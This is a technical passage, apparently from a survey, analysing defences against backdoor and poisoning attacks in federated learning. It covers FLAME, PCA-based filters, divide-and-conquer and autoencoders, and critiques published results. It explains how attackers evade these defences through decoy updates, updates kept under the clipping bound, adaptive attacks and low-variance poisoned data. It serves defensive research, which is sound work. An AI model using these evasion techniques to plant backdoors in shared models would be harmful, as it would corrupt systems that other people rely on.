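The server starts with the global model $G_t$ and the local models $W_1, \dots, W_n$.

1. Cluster. It computes the cosine distance between every pair of local models and runs HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of $n/2 + 1$. It accepts the set $A$ of $L$ clients in the resulting cluster.
2. Measure. It computes the length of every update, $e_i = \|W_i - G_t\|$, including the ones it has just rejected, and takes the median, $S_t$.
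3. Clip. It shortens any accepted update longer than $S_t$ to that length, without changing its direction.
4. Average. It gives every accepted client the same weight.
5. Add noise. It adds a separate random number to each parameter, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_t = \lambda S_t$.

The new global model is

$$G_{t+1} = G_t + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i \in A} \min\!\left(1, \frac{S_t}{e_i}\right)(W_i - G_t) + N(0, \sigma_t^2 I).$$

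Clipping limits boosted updates, whose direction may look normal. Suppose seven honest updates have lengths 0.7, 0.8 and so on up to 1.3, and three malicious ones have length 50. The median of all ten lengths is 1.15, so if a malicious update passed the filter, the server shrinks it from 50 to 1.15.

The clipping bound has to fall during training because honest updates get shorter. On network traffic from household devices, Nguyen and colleagues found that a fixed bound of 0.5 stopped the backdoor but reduced main-task accuracy to zero. A fixed bound of 10 left backdoor accuracy at 100% when attackers poisoned at least 35% of their data. The median bound stopped the backdoor and kept main-task accuracy high.

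An honest majority keeps the median within the range of honest update lengths, but the attacker can still move it within that range. Nguyen and colleagues therefore slightly overstate its robustness when they describe it as a bound that the attacker can't influence. In the example, the honest updates alone have a median of 1.0. Three very long malicious updates raise it to 1.15, and three of length zero would lower it to 0.85.

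Clipping and noise also work less well if the filter rejects honest clients and keeps malicious ones. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server accepts everyone, the malicious updates can move the model by at most $0.2S_t$. If the filter keeps only 51 clients, including all 20 attackers, the limit rises to $0.39S_t$.

The noise added to each parameter is small, with $\lambda$ set to 0.001 for images and text and 0.01 for device traffic. Over the 2.7 million parameters of the CIFAR-10 network, it adds up to a vector about $1.6S_t$ long, which is longer than any clipped update. Almost all of that length is in directions unrelated to the backdoor. Along any single direction the noise is typically $0.001S_t$, while one malicious update of length $S_t$, averaged with 50 others, moves the model by $0.02S_t$. The noise is therefore too small to cancel the malicious shift. If it works, it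 probably disrupts the particular combination of parameters that the backdoor needs while disrupting the main task less.

### Main results

Nguyen and colleagues tested FLAME on the same three tasks as Auror: Reddit, CIFAR-10 and device traffic. The Reddit model has about 20 million parameters. The CIFAR-10 tests had 100 clients, 20% of them malicious. In the device traffic task, the backdoor makes the model classify traffic from Mirai malware as normal.

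The attacks include constrain-and-scale and the edge-case backdoor. A distributed backdoor attack splits the trigger into parts and gives each malicious client one part to train on. The projected-gradient attack keeps each malicious model within a set distance of the global model.

| Attack | Dataset | Backdoor accuracy, no defence | Backdoor accuracy, FLAME | Main-task accuracy, no defence | Main-task accuracy, FLAME |
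|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrain-and-scale | Reddit | 100% | 0% | 22.6% | 22.3% |
| Constrain-and-scale | CIFAR-10 | 81.9% | 0% | 89.8% | 91.9% |
| Constrain-and-scale | Device traffic | 100% | 0% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Distributed backdoor | CIFAR-10 | 93.8% | 3.2% | 57.4% | 76.2% |
| Edge-case backdoor | CIFAR-10 | 42.8% | 4.0% | 84.3% | 79.3% |
| Projected gradient | CIFAR-10 | 56.1% | 0.5% | 68.8% | 65.1% |

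The FLAME paper also reports that the defense stopped all 90 image backdoors, five word backdoors and 13 kinds of Mirai attack tested. Under an untargeted attack on CIFAR-10, main-task accuracy was 91.3% with FLAME and 46.7% without it.

Main-task accuracy fell by 5 points under the edge-case attack and by nearly 4 points under the projected-gradient attack, although the paper reports a loss of less than 0.4% in all experiments. The reported figure is correct for the constrain-and-scale attack.

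On CIFAR-10, FLAME, the median of each parameter, and a differential-privacy baseline that clips updates and adds noise all reduced backdoor accuracy to 0%. The median and the baseline did this without a filter, but their main-task accuracy was only 50.1% and 78.9%, compared with 91.9% for FLAME.

### How much the filter contributes

Nguyen and colleagues report how well the filter did against constrain-and-scale:

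| Dataset | Precision | Share of accepted updates that were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 22.2% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 86.2% |
| Device traffic | 59.5% | 100% |

The low precision comes from rejecting honest updates. On Reddit and device traffic, the filter missed no attackers.

Judging by some of these figures, the number of rejections seems to barely depend on the number of attackers. If each test had 100 clients, a server that always rejected 42 of them would have a precision of 23.8% with 10 attackers among the 42, and 59.5% with 25. This matches the experiment with 40 malicious clients, in which the server also removed 42. The CIFAR-10 figures are consistent with the server accepting 50 honest and 8 malicious clients, which would make 86.2% of the accepted clients honest. On this reading, the filter caught 10 of 18 attackers and rejected 32 of 82 honest clients. Having 18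 attackers in 100 clients is slightly below the paper's 20%, perhaps because the figures are averages over several rounds.

Rejecting so many honest clients may do little harm when their data is similar. Nguyen and colleagues found that, with only honest clients, device-traffic models needed 1.67 extra rounds on average, and at most four, to reach 99% of the accuracy they had without FLAME.

The filter did worst when the attackers each poisoned a different share of their data. It caught none of them in that test, which Nguyen and colleagues ran on device traffic with 200 clients, 80 of them malicious.

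With the filter alone, backdoor accuracy was 100%, and only 33% of the accepted clients were honest. The server must therefore have accepted all 80 attackers and about 40 of the 120 honest clients. The filter increased the malicious share from 40% of all clients to two-thirds of those whose updates were averaged.

The full system reduced backdoor accuracy to 0%, with main-task accuracy at 100%, although two-thirds of the accepted clients were still malicious. Nguyen and colleagues explain that attackers have to weaken their updates to bring them close to honest ones, and that noise then removes the remaining backdoor effect. Clipping alone seems unlikely to have removed the backdoor, because it still allows each malicious update a length of $S_t$. The filter made the backdoor harder to remove by clipping and noise in this test, however much each of them contributed.

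The noise ablation is more favourable to the filter. On device traffic with 40 of 100 clients malicious, Nguyen and colleagues added noise of a fixed standard deviation $\sigma$ and switched on the other parts one at a time. Each cell gives backdoor accuracy, then main-task accuracy.

| $\sigma$ | Noise only | Filter and noise | Filter, clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 80.5% | 0% / 100% |
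| 0.08 | 3.5% / 66.7% | 0% / 66.7% | 0% / 100% |
| 0.10 | 0% / 54.2% | 0% / 66.1% | 0% / 87.6% |

With the filter, the weakest noise was enough to remove the backdoor. Noise alone had to be ten times stronger, and it nearly halved main-task accuracy. This is good evidence that filtering helps against attackers who don't disguise their updates. It is less clear why the filter reduced main-task accuracy to 80.5% with the weakest noise, or why clipping restored it.

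The table has no column for clipping and noise without the filter. Clipping might have removed the backdoor by itself at $\sigma = 0.01$, in which case the filter would have added nothing. The differential-privacy baseline is the closest comparison, but its results may also differ from FLAME's because of how it sets the bound and the noise.

Another comparison replaces HDBSCAN with k-means, the median bound with a fixed bound of 1.0, and the scaled noise with a fixed standard deviation of 0.01. On CIFAR-10, this version had a backdoor accuracy of 51.9% and a main-task accuracy of 60.2%, compared with 0% and 89.9% for FLAME in the same scenario. Nguyen and colleagues credit FLAME's ability to adapt to each round, but the comparison changes all three parts together, so we can't tell whether HDBSCAN filtered better than k-means or whether a bound of 1.0 was wrong for this model.

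### The noise guarantee

Nguyen and colleagues also offer a theorem that enough noise makes the global model free of backdoors. The argument uses differential privacy, a limit on how much a change in the training data can affect an algorithm's output. An algorithm $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D_1$ and $D_2$ that differ in one record and any set of outputs $O$,

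$$\Pr[M(D_1) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D_2) \in O] + \delta.$$

Let $D_1$ be poisoned data and $D_2$ the clean version. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, training on the poisoned data can't be much more likely to produce a backdoored model than training on the clean data, and clean data almost never produces one. A version for datasets that differ in many records has a larger $\varepsilon$. FLAME takes its noise level from the standard formula,

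$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}}.$$

The guarantee weakens as $\varepsilon$ grows. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026), a study of backdoors in differentially private federated learning, uses $\varepsilon = 1$ in its experiments, so an outcome can become at most 2.7 times as likely, apart from $\delta$. Nguyen and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 395 for device traffic, 3,705 for images and 4,191 for text. Even at 395, the theorem rules out nothing of practical interest. The factor $e^\varepsilon$ has 172 digits, so a backdoor with a probability of one in $10^{171}$ on clean data could be certain on poisoned data without violating the limit.

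More noise would strengthen the guarantee but ruin the model. By the formula, an $\varepsilon$ of 1 on CIFAR-10 would need 3,705 times as much noise. The standard deviation for each parameter would then be $3.7S_t$, which is more than the length of an entire clipped update. The usual proof of the formula applies only when $\varepsilon$ is below 1.

A second theorem is supposed to explain why filtering and clipping reduce the noise needed. It holds that malicious models with unusual angles or large magnitudes are more sensitive, meaning that their outputs depend more strongly on individual training examples. Nguyen and colleagues prove this for a linear model, where the output is

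$$w \cdot x = \|w\|\,\|x\|\cos\theta.$$

A longer weight vector $w$ can clearly change the output more. The argument about angles is weaker, because $\theta$ is the angle between the weights and an input $x$, whereas the filter measures angles between clients' models. For deep networks, FLAME relies on experiments and acknowledges that a proof remains an open problem even when all the training data is in one place. The evidence for its noise level is therefore the ablation, which covers particular attacks.

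### The dispute over attacks that claim to bypass FLAME

Researchers soon claimed in two papers that their attacks could get past FLAME, and Nguyen and colleagues replied to both in a 2023 extended version of their own paper. In one of the two, Jing Xu and colleagues described a distributed backdoor attack on models that learn from graphs. Nguyen and colleagues found that Xu and colleagues had tested FLAME's clustering without the clipping and noise, and Xu and colleagues corrected the claim. Their result therefore doesn't count against the full system, but it is still unclear how well the clustering filter works alone.

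The other was 3DFed, by Haoyang Li and colleagues, which combines a constraint on training with added noise and decoy models. Nguyen and colleagues objected that the part aimed at FLAME addresses only clipping. That part tries to keep malicious updates below the length bound, which changes every round, so no fixed setting is likely to succeed. This objection is not decisive, because an attacker could estimate the bound by training honest models on its own clients' data, and clipping would only slightly shorten an update that was just over the bound.

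They then ran the original 3DFed code at least 50 times for each starting model. The starting models had already been trained for different numbers of epochs (passes over the data). The table gives backdoor accuracy under FLAME.

| Dataset | As reported for 3DFed | In the replication |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.9% | 53.9% after 200 epochs; 9.9% after 400 to 800 |
| MNIST | 96% | 19.1% after 10 epochs, rising to 29.2% after 50 |
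| Tiny-ImageNet (200 image classes) | 96% | about 0.6% after 20 to 40 epochs |

The replication casts serious doubt on the original figures, but it supports FLAME less consistently than Nguyen and colleagues suggest. They conclude that backdoor accuracy approaches random guessing as the global model converges. This holds on CIFAR-10, where guessing among ten classes gives 10%, but on MNIST backdoor accuracy rises with further training and ends at almost 30%. At 200 epochs, the starting point in the 3DFed paper, more than half the CIFAR-10 test images still triggered the backdoor.

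Nguyen and colleagues also objected that neither attack accounted for the noise. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) presents an attack optimised against the clustering, clipping and noise together. The paper reports breaking FLAME with two malicious clients out of 20, far below the honest-majority limit, without reducing accuracy on ordinary inputs. If the result is confirmed, FLAME's protection depends on attackers not knowing about the defence or not adapting to it.

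*Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (2025) calls FLAME the most effective federated backdoor defence and reports an attack that outperforms the distributed backdoor when FLAME is running. The attack's triggers give poisoned images features similar to those of ordinary images in the target class, so the malicious models resemble honest ones without an explicit penalty for differing from them.

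### Independent evaluations

Other researchers have reported very different results for FLAME. *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* (2023) reports a backdoor accuracy of 79.2% under FLAME in its default scenario, without an adaptive attacker, and attributes this to FLAME's reliance on cosine distance. The paper also proposes a rival defence, MESAS, which uses six measures, so the researchers had a reason to choose conditions in which one measure fails.

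Differences in set-up make such results hard to compare. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for federated backdoors, finds major inconsistencies in the threat models and settings of attack and defence papers, including 3DFed. Implementations of FLAME can also differ. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) uses the original cluster size, the median bound and noise of 0.001 times the bound, but doesn't list HDBSCAN's single-cluster option among its settings. That option can determine whether the server accepts any updates.

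*Breaking the Illusion* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the most informative evaluation, comparing nine defences under the same conditions. The tests used 100 clients, with 25 taking part in each round and 30% malicious. Attackers poisoned 20% of their data with a distributed backdoor. A defence counted as successful if it kept backdoor accuracy below 20% and reduced main-task accuracy by no more than 3%.

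In Ye and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, FLAME met this standard in most data splits, but backdoor accuracy was 91.9% under the most uneven Dirichlet split ($\alpha = 0.1$). Nguyen and colleagues had found that FLAME kept backdoor accuracy at 0% on very uneven data even when its filter missed the attackers. The two tests used different attacks, but the later result shows that clipping and noise can't be relied on to make up for a failed filter. Across the nine defences, Ye and colleagues found that those with detection recall above 95% generally succeeded, while lower recall let in enough malicious updates to leave backdoor accuracy high.

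Defences also failed for reasons other than uneven data. Almost every defence failed in almost every setting on CINIC-10, which has the same number of classes as CIFAR-10 but 4.5 times as many images, with more variation among them. Failures also became more common with larger networks. Ye and colleagues suggest that honest models differ more from each other when the task is harder, which hides the difference made by the backdoor.

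Ye and colleagues also varied how long the malicious clients trained. When each client had images from only two classes, FLAME stopped attackers who trained for three, six or nine epochs per round but failed against those who trained for one. This weakens the assumption behind FLAME that clipping and noise will neutralise any malicious update close enough to benign ones to pass the filter. They still recommend FLAME, as well as FreqFed and FLShield (a defence in which clients check one another's models), when clients' data differs only mildly.

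## Principal components and singular vectors

The clustering methods described so far compare clients two at a time. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses all the updates together to find the directions along which they vary most. If several attackers shift their updates the same way, the direction of that shift can be one of these, even when the shift is too small to show in the distance between any two clients.

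### Components, scores and singular values

Suppose $n$ clients send updates $u_1, \dots, u_n$, each with $d$ parameters. PCA first subtracts the mean, leaving $x_i = u_i - \bar u$. This also cancels the global model, so PCA gives the same result for updates and for whole local models. Along a direction $v$ of length 1, the variance of the updates is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i \cdot v)^2 .$$

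The first principal component is the direction $v$ along which the clients' updates vary most. The second is the direction of greatest variance among those at right angles to the first, and so on. Client $i$'s score on a component $v$ is $x_i \cdot v$.

The singular value decomposition finds all the components at once. If the rows of the matrix $X$ are the centred updates, it rewrites $X$ as

$$X = U S V^{\top},$$

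where the columns of $U$ and $V$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 and $S$ holds the singular values $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$ on its diagonal. The columns of $V$, called right singular vectors, are the principal components, and the variance along the $j$-th is $s_j^2/n$. "The top right singular vector of the centred updates" and "the first principal component" are therefore the same direction.

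In a small example, ten clients each send an update with two parameters. Four honest clients send (1, 0) and four send (−1, 0). Two malicious clients send (1, 2) and (−1, 2). The variance is 1 along the first parameter and 0.64 along the second, so the first component lies along the first parameter, where the honest clients differ. Every client scores 1 or −1 on this component, so the scores don't separate the malicious clients from the honest ones. If the malicious clients raise their second value from 2 to 3, the variance along that parameter becomes 1.44 and the first component switches to it. The honest clients then score −0.6 and the malicious ones 2.4.

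### When the first component points at the attackers

The switch happens at a shift that can be calculated in general. Let a fraction $e$ of the clients be malicious, and suppose their updates scatter as honest ones do but around a mean shifted by the vector $D$. Measured along $D$, the honest mean is at 0, the malicious mean is at $|D|$ and the overall mean is at $e|D|$. The gap between the two groups adds a variance of

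$$(1-e)\,(e|D|)^2 + e\,\big((1-e)|D|\big)^2 = e(1-e)\,|D|^2$$

along $D$, and none at right angles to it. Let $\lambda$ be the largest variance of the honest updates in any direction. If $D$ is perpendicular to that direction and the honest updates don't vary along $D$ at all, the first component points at the attackers when

$$e(1-e)\,|D|^2 > \lambda, \qquad\text{or}\qquad |D| > \sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{e(1-e)}} .$$

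| Malicious fraction | Shift needed, $\lambda = 1$ | Shift needed, $\lambda = 4$ | Resulting movement of the mean, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.1 | 14.3 | 0.14 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 6.7 | 0.33 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 5.0 | 0.50 |
| 40% | 2.0 | 4.1 | 0.82 |

A small group of attackers must shift their updates much further than a large group before the shift dominates the first component. When honest clients' data differ more, $\lambda$ is larger, and attackers can shift their updates further without dominating that component. Attackers who all send the same update are slightly easier to find, because they add no scatter to the honest direction. With 20% of clients malicious and $\lambda = 1$, sending identical updates lowers the shift needed from 2.5 to 2.24.

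The first component can also align with $D$ without separating attackers from honest clients. If $D$ lies along the leading direction of the honest updates, even a tiny shift adds to the variance in that direction. But with $\lambda = 4$, the honest scores have a standard deviation of 2, so attackers shifted by 2 would be well inside the honest range.

These thresholds assume enough clients to estimate the variances accurately. A round has far more parameters than clients, and chance similarities between honest updates can then look like a common direction. For independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every parameter, a standard result on random matrices replaces the condition with roughly

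$$e(1-e)\,|D|^2 > \sigma^2\sqrt{d/n}.$$

PCA can still find attacks that pairwise distances miss. An attacker who shifts 100 of 2.7 million parameters by $5\sigma$ each barely changes the distance to an honest update. If 20 clients out of 100 make the same change, the left side is $400\sigma^2$ and the right side is $164\sigma^2$, so the attackers' scores on the first component should be clearly separated from the honest clients' scores. The shared change raises the dot product of two attackers' updates by about $2{,}500\sigma^2$, against a chance variation of $1{,}643\sigma^2$. That is weak evidence for any one pair, but 20 attackers form 190 pairs, and the first component combines them all. With two attackers among ten clients, the right side rises to $520\sigma^2$, which exceeds the left side, and the attack would probably go unnoticed.

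### Label flipping on two components

Tolpegin and colleagues' defence against label flipping deals with the shortage of clients in two ways. It keeps only the changes to parameters that feed the output for the suspected source class, whose images the attackers relabel. It also pools these changes from many rounds, then standardises them and plots two principal components.

In the tests by Tolpegin and colleagues, five of 50 clients took part in each round, so pooling rounds 10 to 200 gives about 950 vectors. For the CIFAR-10 network, each vector has 128 weights because the layer before the output has 128 features. They plotted the results on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST with 2%, 4%, 10% and 20% of clients malicious, and honest and malicious updates formed visibly separate groups in every plot.

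At 2% there is only one malicious client, which the server would select in about one round in ten, so about 19 of the 950 points are malicious. By the table above, these points would need a shift of about seven honest standard deviations to dominate the first component. A smaller shift can show up in a two-component plot, because the variance from the attack only has to exceed the second-largest honest variance.

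Pooling updates from 190 rounds could have caused a different problem, because updates change as the model learns and this drift might have been the largest source of variation. Tolpegin and colleagues found no sign of it. Their pseudocode may explain why. As written, it measures each client's changes from the new global model, which is the average of that round's local models, instead of from the model the clients started with. That would remove any movement the five clients had in common.

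The algorithm ends with a plot instead of a decision rule, so the tests produced no detection recall or false-positive rate. If the server doesn't know the source class, someone has to judge ten plots for CIFAR-10, one for each class.

Pooling also delays detection, though this may not matter early in training. When malicious clients took part only in the first 75 rounds, the model's recall on the source class recovered, usually soon after they left. But when at least one malicious client took part in the final round, source-class recall was on average 12 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 24 points lower on Fashion-MNIST than when none did. The server therefore has to identify the attackers before the last rounds.

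Tolpegin and colleagues left non-IID data to future work, along with attackers who relabel only some of their source-class images. They expected the method to work against model poisoning and backdoors, because updates from those attacks also tend to differ from honest ones, but they didn't test this.

### Spectral signatures and robust mean estimation

In 2018, Tran, Li and Madry introduced spectral signatures, an automatic rule that uses the scores to find backdoor examples in a training set held in one place. They took the features that a trained network computes for all images with one label, projected them onto the top singular vector, discarded the images with the largest squared scores and retrained the network.

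The reasoning behind such rules comes from robust mean estimation, the problem of estimating an average when someone has corrupted part of the data. To move the mean by $\delta$, a fraction $e$ of attackers has to shift its values by $\delta/e$. By the formula above, this adds a variance of

$$e(1-e)\left(\frac{\delta}{e}\right)^2 = \frac{1-e}{e}\,\delta^2 .$$

An attack that moves the mean a long way therefore creates a direction of unusually large variance, which the server can look for. If the server keeps removing outliers until no direction has a variance above $\lambda$, the remaining attackers can move the mean by only about $\sqrt{e\lambda/(1-e)}$. When 20% of the updates are malicious and $\lambda = 1$, this formula gives 0.5, as in the last column of the table.

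This limit applies to one round, but attackers can push in the same direction in every round they join. The server also needs an estimate of how much variance is normal among honest clients.

### The divide-and-conquer filter

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, a paper from 2021, brought this approach to federated learning and credited the earlier spectral defences. Their filter, divide-and-conquer (DnC), targets untargeted attacks. They argue that a malicious update does damage only if it deviates substantially from the honest ones along some direction. The server needs an upper limit $m$ on the number of malicious clients and a setting $c$ for how many clients to remove per assumed attacker. It then works as follows:

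1. Pick $b$ parameters at random and keep only those entries of every update.
2. Subtract the mean and find the top right singular vector $v$.
3. Give each client the score $s_i = (x_i \cdot v)^2$.
4. Mark the $c \cdot m$ clients with the highest scores for removal.
5. Repeat with new random parameters, and average only the updates that survive every repetition.

If the honest values are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 and the malicious values are 1.4 and 1.6, the mean is 0.64. The malicious scores are 0.57 and 0.92, and the highest honest score is 0.29. With $m = 2$ and $c = 1$, the server removes both attackers.

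A decoy defeats this rule, as it does k-means. If a third malicious client sends 20, the mean rises to 3.06, which is closer to 1.4 and 1.6 than to any honest value. With $m = 3$, the server removes 20, 0.1 and 0.2 and keeps the other two attackers. The average of the accepted values is 0.84, compared with 0.3 for the honest clients alone. Repetition doesn't help if the decoy is extreme in every parameter, because each repetition starts again with all the clients. Removing one client at a time and recomputing the mean would work here, because it would remove 20 first, then 1.6, then 1.4.

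The server can compute every score from a table of the dot products between the $n$ clients' updates, so it doesn't need to decompose a full $d \times d$ matrix. Such a decomposition takes time and memory proportional to $d^3$, which Shejwalkar and Houmansadr give as one reason for sampling parameters. Sampling weakens the evidence. In the example of 100 clients and 100 altered parameters, sampling 10,000 parameters reduces the added variance on average from $400\sigma^2$ to $1.5\sigma^2$, while the amount needed falls only from $164\sigma^2$ to $10\sigma^2$. Sampling should do less harm against attacks that change every parameter substantially, the kind the paper studies.

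The paper reports the largest loss of accuracy that any tested attack caused, in percentage points:

| Dataset and network | Best earlier defence, as reported | DnC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 36.8 | 6.1 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 32.5 | 6.3 |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 11.6 | 1.8 |
| MNIST | 4.4 | 1.9 |

In all four cases, the strongest attack on DnC was one that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr had designed specifically against it, which makes the right-hand column more convincing. The other column understates how well earlier defenses did on two of the datasets. The paper's results also include adaptive federated averaging, which rejects updates based on their cosine similarity to a weighted average. Its largest loss was 3.4 points on Purchase and 2.5 on MNIST. DnC still did better, but by a much smaller margin than in the table. On CIFAR-10, adaptive federated averaging lost more than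 40 points, so DnC's advantage there is real.

Those four tests used IID data. The paper also proves that DnC removes malicious updates under certain conditions, including that honest updates are independent draws from the same distribution. For FEMNIST, whose clients hold non-IID data, the paper claims a substantial improvement only when the attacker doesn't know the honest clients' updates.

The filter depends heavily on $m$. If there are more attackers than the server assumed, some may get through. If there are fewer, or none, the filter still removes at least $c \cdot m$ clients, and more if different repetitions flag different honest clients. With 50 clients, $m = 10$ and $c = 1$, a round without an attack loses at least a fifth of its updates.

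### Directions learned from earlier rounds

When the server computes the components from the current round's updates, malicious updates affect them. *SpectralKrum* (Tripathi, Sharma et al., 2025) instead computes them from the combined updates of up to 50 earlier rounds, which should contain less malicious influence because they have already been filtered. The server projects each new update onto these components and applies Krum's nearest-neighbour rule to the projections. It then rejects any selected update whose reconstruction error, the size of the part outside the components, is too large. Autoencoder methods use the same measure.

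The published settings conflict with the algorithm. They specify 50 components from 50 past updates, but the server first discards the longest tenth and the shortest tenth of the updates, and the remaining 40 can't yield 50 components. By the paper's rule, the server should then fall back on the median of each parameter. The reported results differ from those for the median, so the code probably uses fewer components.

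Tripathi and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with very uneven data (Dirichlet, $\alpha = 0.1$) and 10 of 100 clients taking part in each round. The results below show main-task accuracy with two attackers, averaged over all rounds. The comparison includes the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, and a variant of DnC rather than the original algorithm. In the subspace-aware attack, the attacker estimates the server's components, keeps the part of a harmful update that lies along them, and rescales the rest to match the rejection threshold.

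| Attack | SpectralKrum | DnC variant | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5% | 51.6% | 57.8% |
| Sign flipping | 49.7% | 50.9% | 52.1% |
| Subspace-aware | 49.7% | 51.1% | 39.6% |
| Min-max | 48.7% | 50.9% | 56.4% |
| Label flipping | 39.0% | 50.5% | 57.1% |

They conclude that spectral defences help when an attack adds variance outside the honest directions, but give no advantage when malicious updates lie within them, as with label flipping. The first claim has some support, since the geometric median lost 18 points under the subspace-aware attack and the two spectral methods lost little or nothing. The second is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The DnC variant lost only about one point under label flipping, and the comparison has no undefended run to show how much damage the attack could do. SpectralKrum also did worse with no attack than under five of the six attacks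 tested, so differences of several points may be due to chance.

The poor result for label flipping is compatible with Tolpegin and colleagues' plots. Their method uses only the weights for the class under attack, and their clients held IID data. SpectralKrum projects the whole update, of which those weights are a small part, and the honest clients' updates in its tests differed greatly from one another.

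### Clustering after projection

A server can also use PCA to reduce the dimension of the updates before clustering them. Projection helps if the discarded directions contain mostly noise, but it can also discard the attack. Suppose the honest updates have a variance of 4 in each of two directions, and 20% of clients are malicious, with a shift of 4 in a third. The attack adds a variance of only 2.56 in that direction, so the top two components exclude it. After projection, the attackers lie among the honest clients, and no clustering algorithm could separate them. Keeping more components reduces this risk but retains more of the noise. Keeping all $n-1$ components leaves the distances between clients unchanged.

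FedDMC, a defence published in 2024, applies PCA and then a binary-tree clustering method meant to cope with noisy points. Gai, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* that FedDMC, like Auror, FLAME and FreqFed, works well only when clients hold similar data.

Their own defence, CLIP-Fed, nevertheless begins with a similar filter. It projects the local models with PCA and runs HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of at least half the clients, following FLAME. Gai and colleagues acknowledge that some malicious models may remain in the accepted cluster. After averaging, the server therefore repairs the global model using CLIP, a pretrained model that links images with text. The server generates its own images and retrains the global model on them so that the model's features and predictions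 agree with CLIP's.

Against four backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, CLIP-Fed had a backdoor accuracy of 0.2% to 2.8%, compared with 2.5% to 4.2% for FLAME. Its main-task accuracy was 77% to 82%, compared with 71% to 73% for FLAME. On CIFAR-100, one attack reached a backdoor accuracy of 38% under FLAME and 0.4% under CLIP-Fed.

CLIP's outside knowledge could account for much of this advantage. An ablation removes each of the two repair steps in turn but keeps the filter. For a pixel-trigger backdoor on CIFAR-10, backdoor accuracy rises from 2.6% to 6.3% without one step and to 7.4% without the other. Both steps help, but the comparison doesn't show whether projecting the models before clustering improved the filter.

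### Poisoned data from diffusion models

An attacker who keeps the added variance small should be able to evade all of these filters. *PCDM* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) claims to do so by changing only the training data. Each malicious client uses its own images to train a small diffusion model, which turns random noise into images step by step. The model takes about 20 coarse steps instead of the usual 1,000 or more and includes an extra noise vector, so its images are vague and distorted but still recognisable. The client keeps the original labels and then trains as instructed. The aim is to reduce overall accuracy.

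The tests had 100 clients, with 20 taking part in each round and 5% to 30% malicious. Client data was either IID or moderately uneven (Dirichlet, $\alpha = 0.5$). Sun and colleagues compared eight detectors, including PCA outlier detection, k-means after PCA, DnC and FedDMC. They report that the detectors did well against label flipping but failed to detect PCDM effectively.

The detector comparison covers only Fashion-MNIST, where the attack did little damage. It also ranks detectors by a composite score of 60 times recall plus 40 times the share of honest updates accepted. A detector that rejects every client would score 60 and one that rejects none would score 40, so a middling score is little evidence that a detector can distinguish malicious updates from honest ones.

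The attack did much more damage on harder tasks. These are the accuracies without a defence, on IID data:

| Dataset | No attackers | 10% malicious | 30% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.7% | 98.4% | 97.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.0% | 86.5% | 84.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.3% | 73.8% | 71.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.7% | 47.6% | 37.3% |

The loss of 3.8 points on Fashion-MNIST fits the variance argument that an attack can't move the average far while staying hidden. When Sun and colleagues adjusted the attack on that dataset, more noise did more damage but also moved the malicious updates further from the honest ones after PCA. The loss of 18 points on CIFAR-100 would be a much more serious challenge to these filters if the attack also went undetected there.

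The PCDM paper's evidence consists partly of plots of the updates' top two principal components on four datasets. Updates from label flipping lie apart from the honest ones. Updates from an earlier attack, which generates images with a different kind of model, lie among the honest ones but bunch together suspiciously. PCDM's updates overlap the honest ones in position and spread. However, this overlap shows only that the attack adds too little variance to reach the top two components. The malicious updates could still be separate from the honest ones on the third or tenth component.

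Sun and colleagues also describe PCDM as a substantial threat to every robust averaging rule they tested, but their figures are less alarming. On CIFAR-100 with a larger network, raising the malicious share of clients from zero to 30% lowered accuracy by 10.7 points with plain averaging, 2.0 with Multi-Krum, and 2.8 with LASA, which filters updates layer by layer. Without an attack, accuracy was 66.0% with plain averaging, 64.0% with LASA, and only 52.7% with Multi-Krum. LASA still reached 61.2% with 30% of clients malicious, so it prevented most of the damage.

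## Autoencoders and reconstruction error

PCA describes normal variation with a few straight directions. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to describe normal variation and can also capture curved patterns. The server trains it on normal updates and then runs each client's update through it. If the autoencoder can't reproduce an update accurately, the server treats that update as suspicious.

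### How an autoencoder scores an update

An autoencoder has two halves. The encoder $f$ turns a vector $x$ into a shorter vector $z = f(x)$, the code, and the decoder $g$ tries to recover $x$ from it. Training adjusts both halves to reduce the reconstruction error,

$$\text{Err}(x) = \|x - g(f(x))\|^2 ,$$

averaged over the training vectors. The code is too short to record every vector exactly, so the network has to rely on regularities in the training data, such as two parameters that usually rise together. An update that breaks those regularities should lose more information in the code and come back distorted. There is no guarantee of this, however, because training only rewards good reconstruction of normal vectors. An autoencoder with a long code could simply learn to copy its input, malicious updates included.

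PCA is the linear case of an autoencoder. If the encoder and decoder only multiply by matrices and the code has $k$ entries, every reconstruction lies in a space of at most $k$ dimensions. For centred data, the first $k$ principal components span the space with the smallest total error. The reconstruction error is then the squared length of the part of the input outside that space. Divide-and-conquer instead rejects clients whose updates lie far out along the first component, although a linear autoencoder would reconstruct those updates well.

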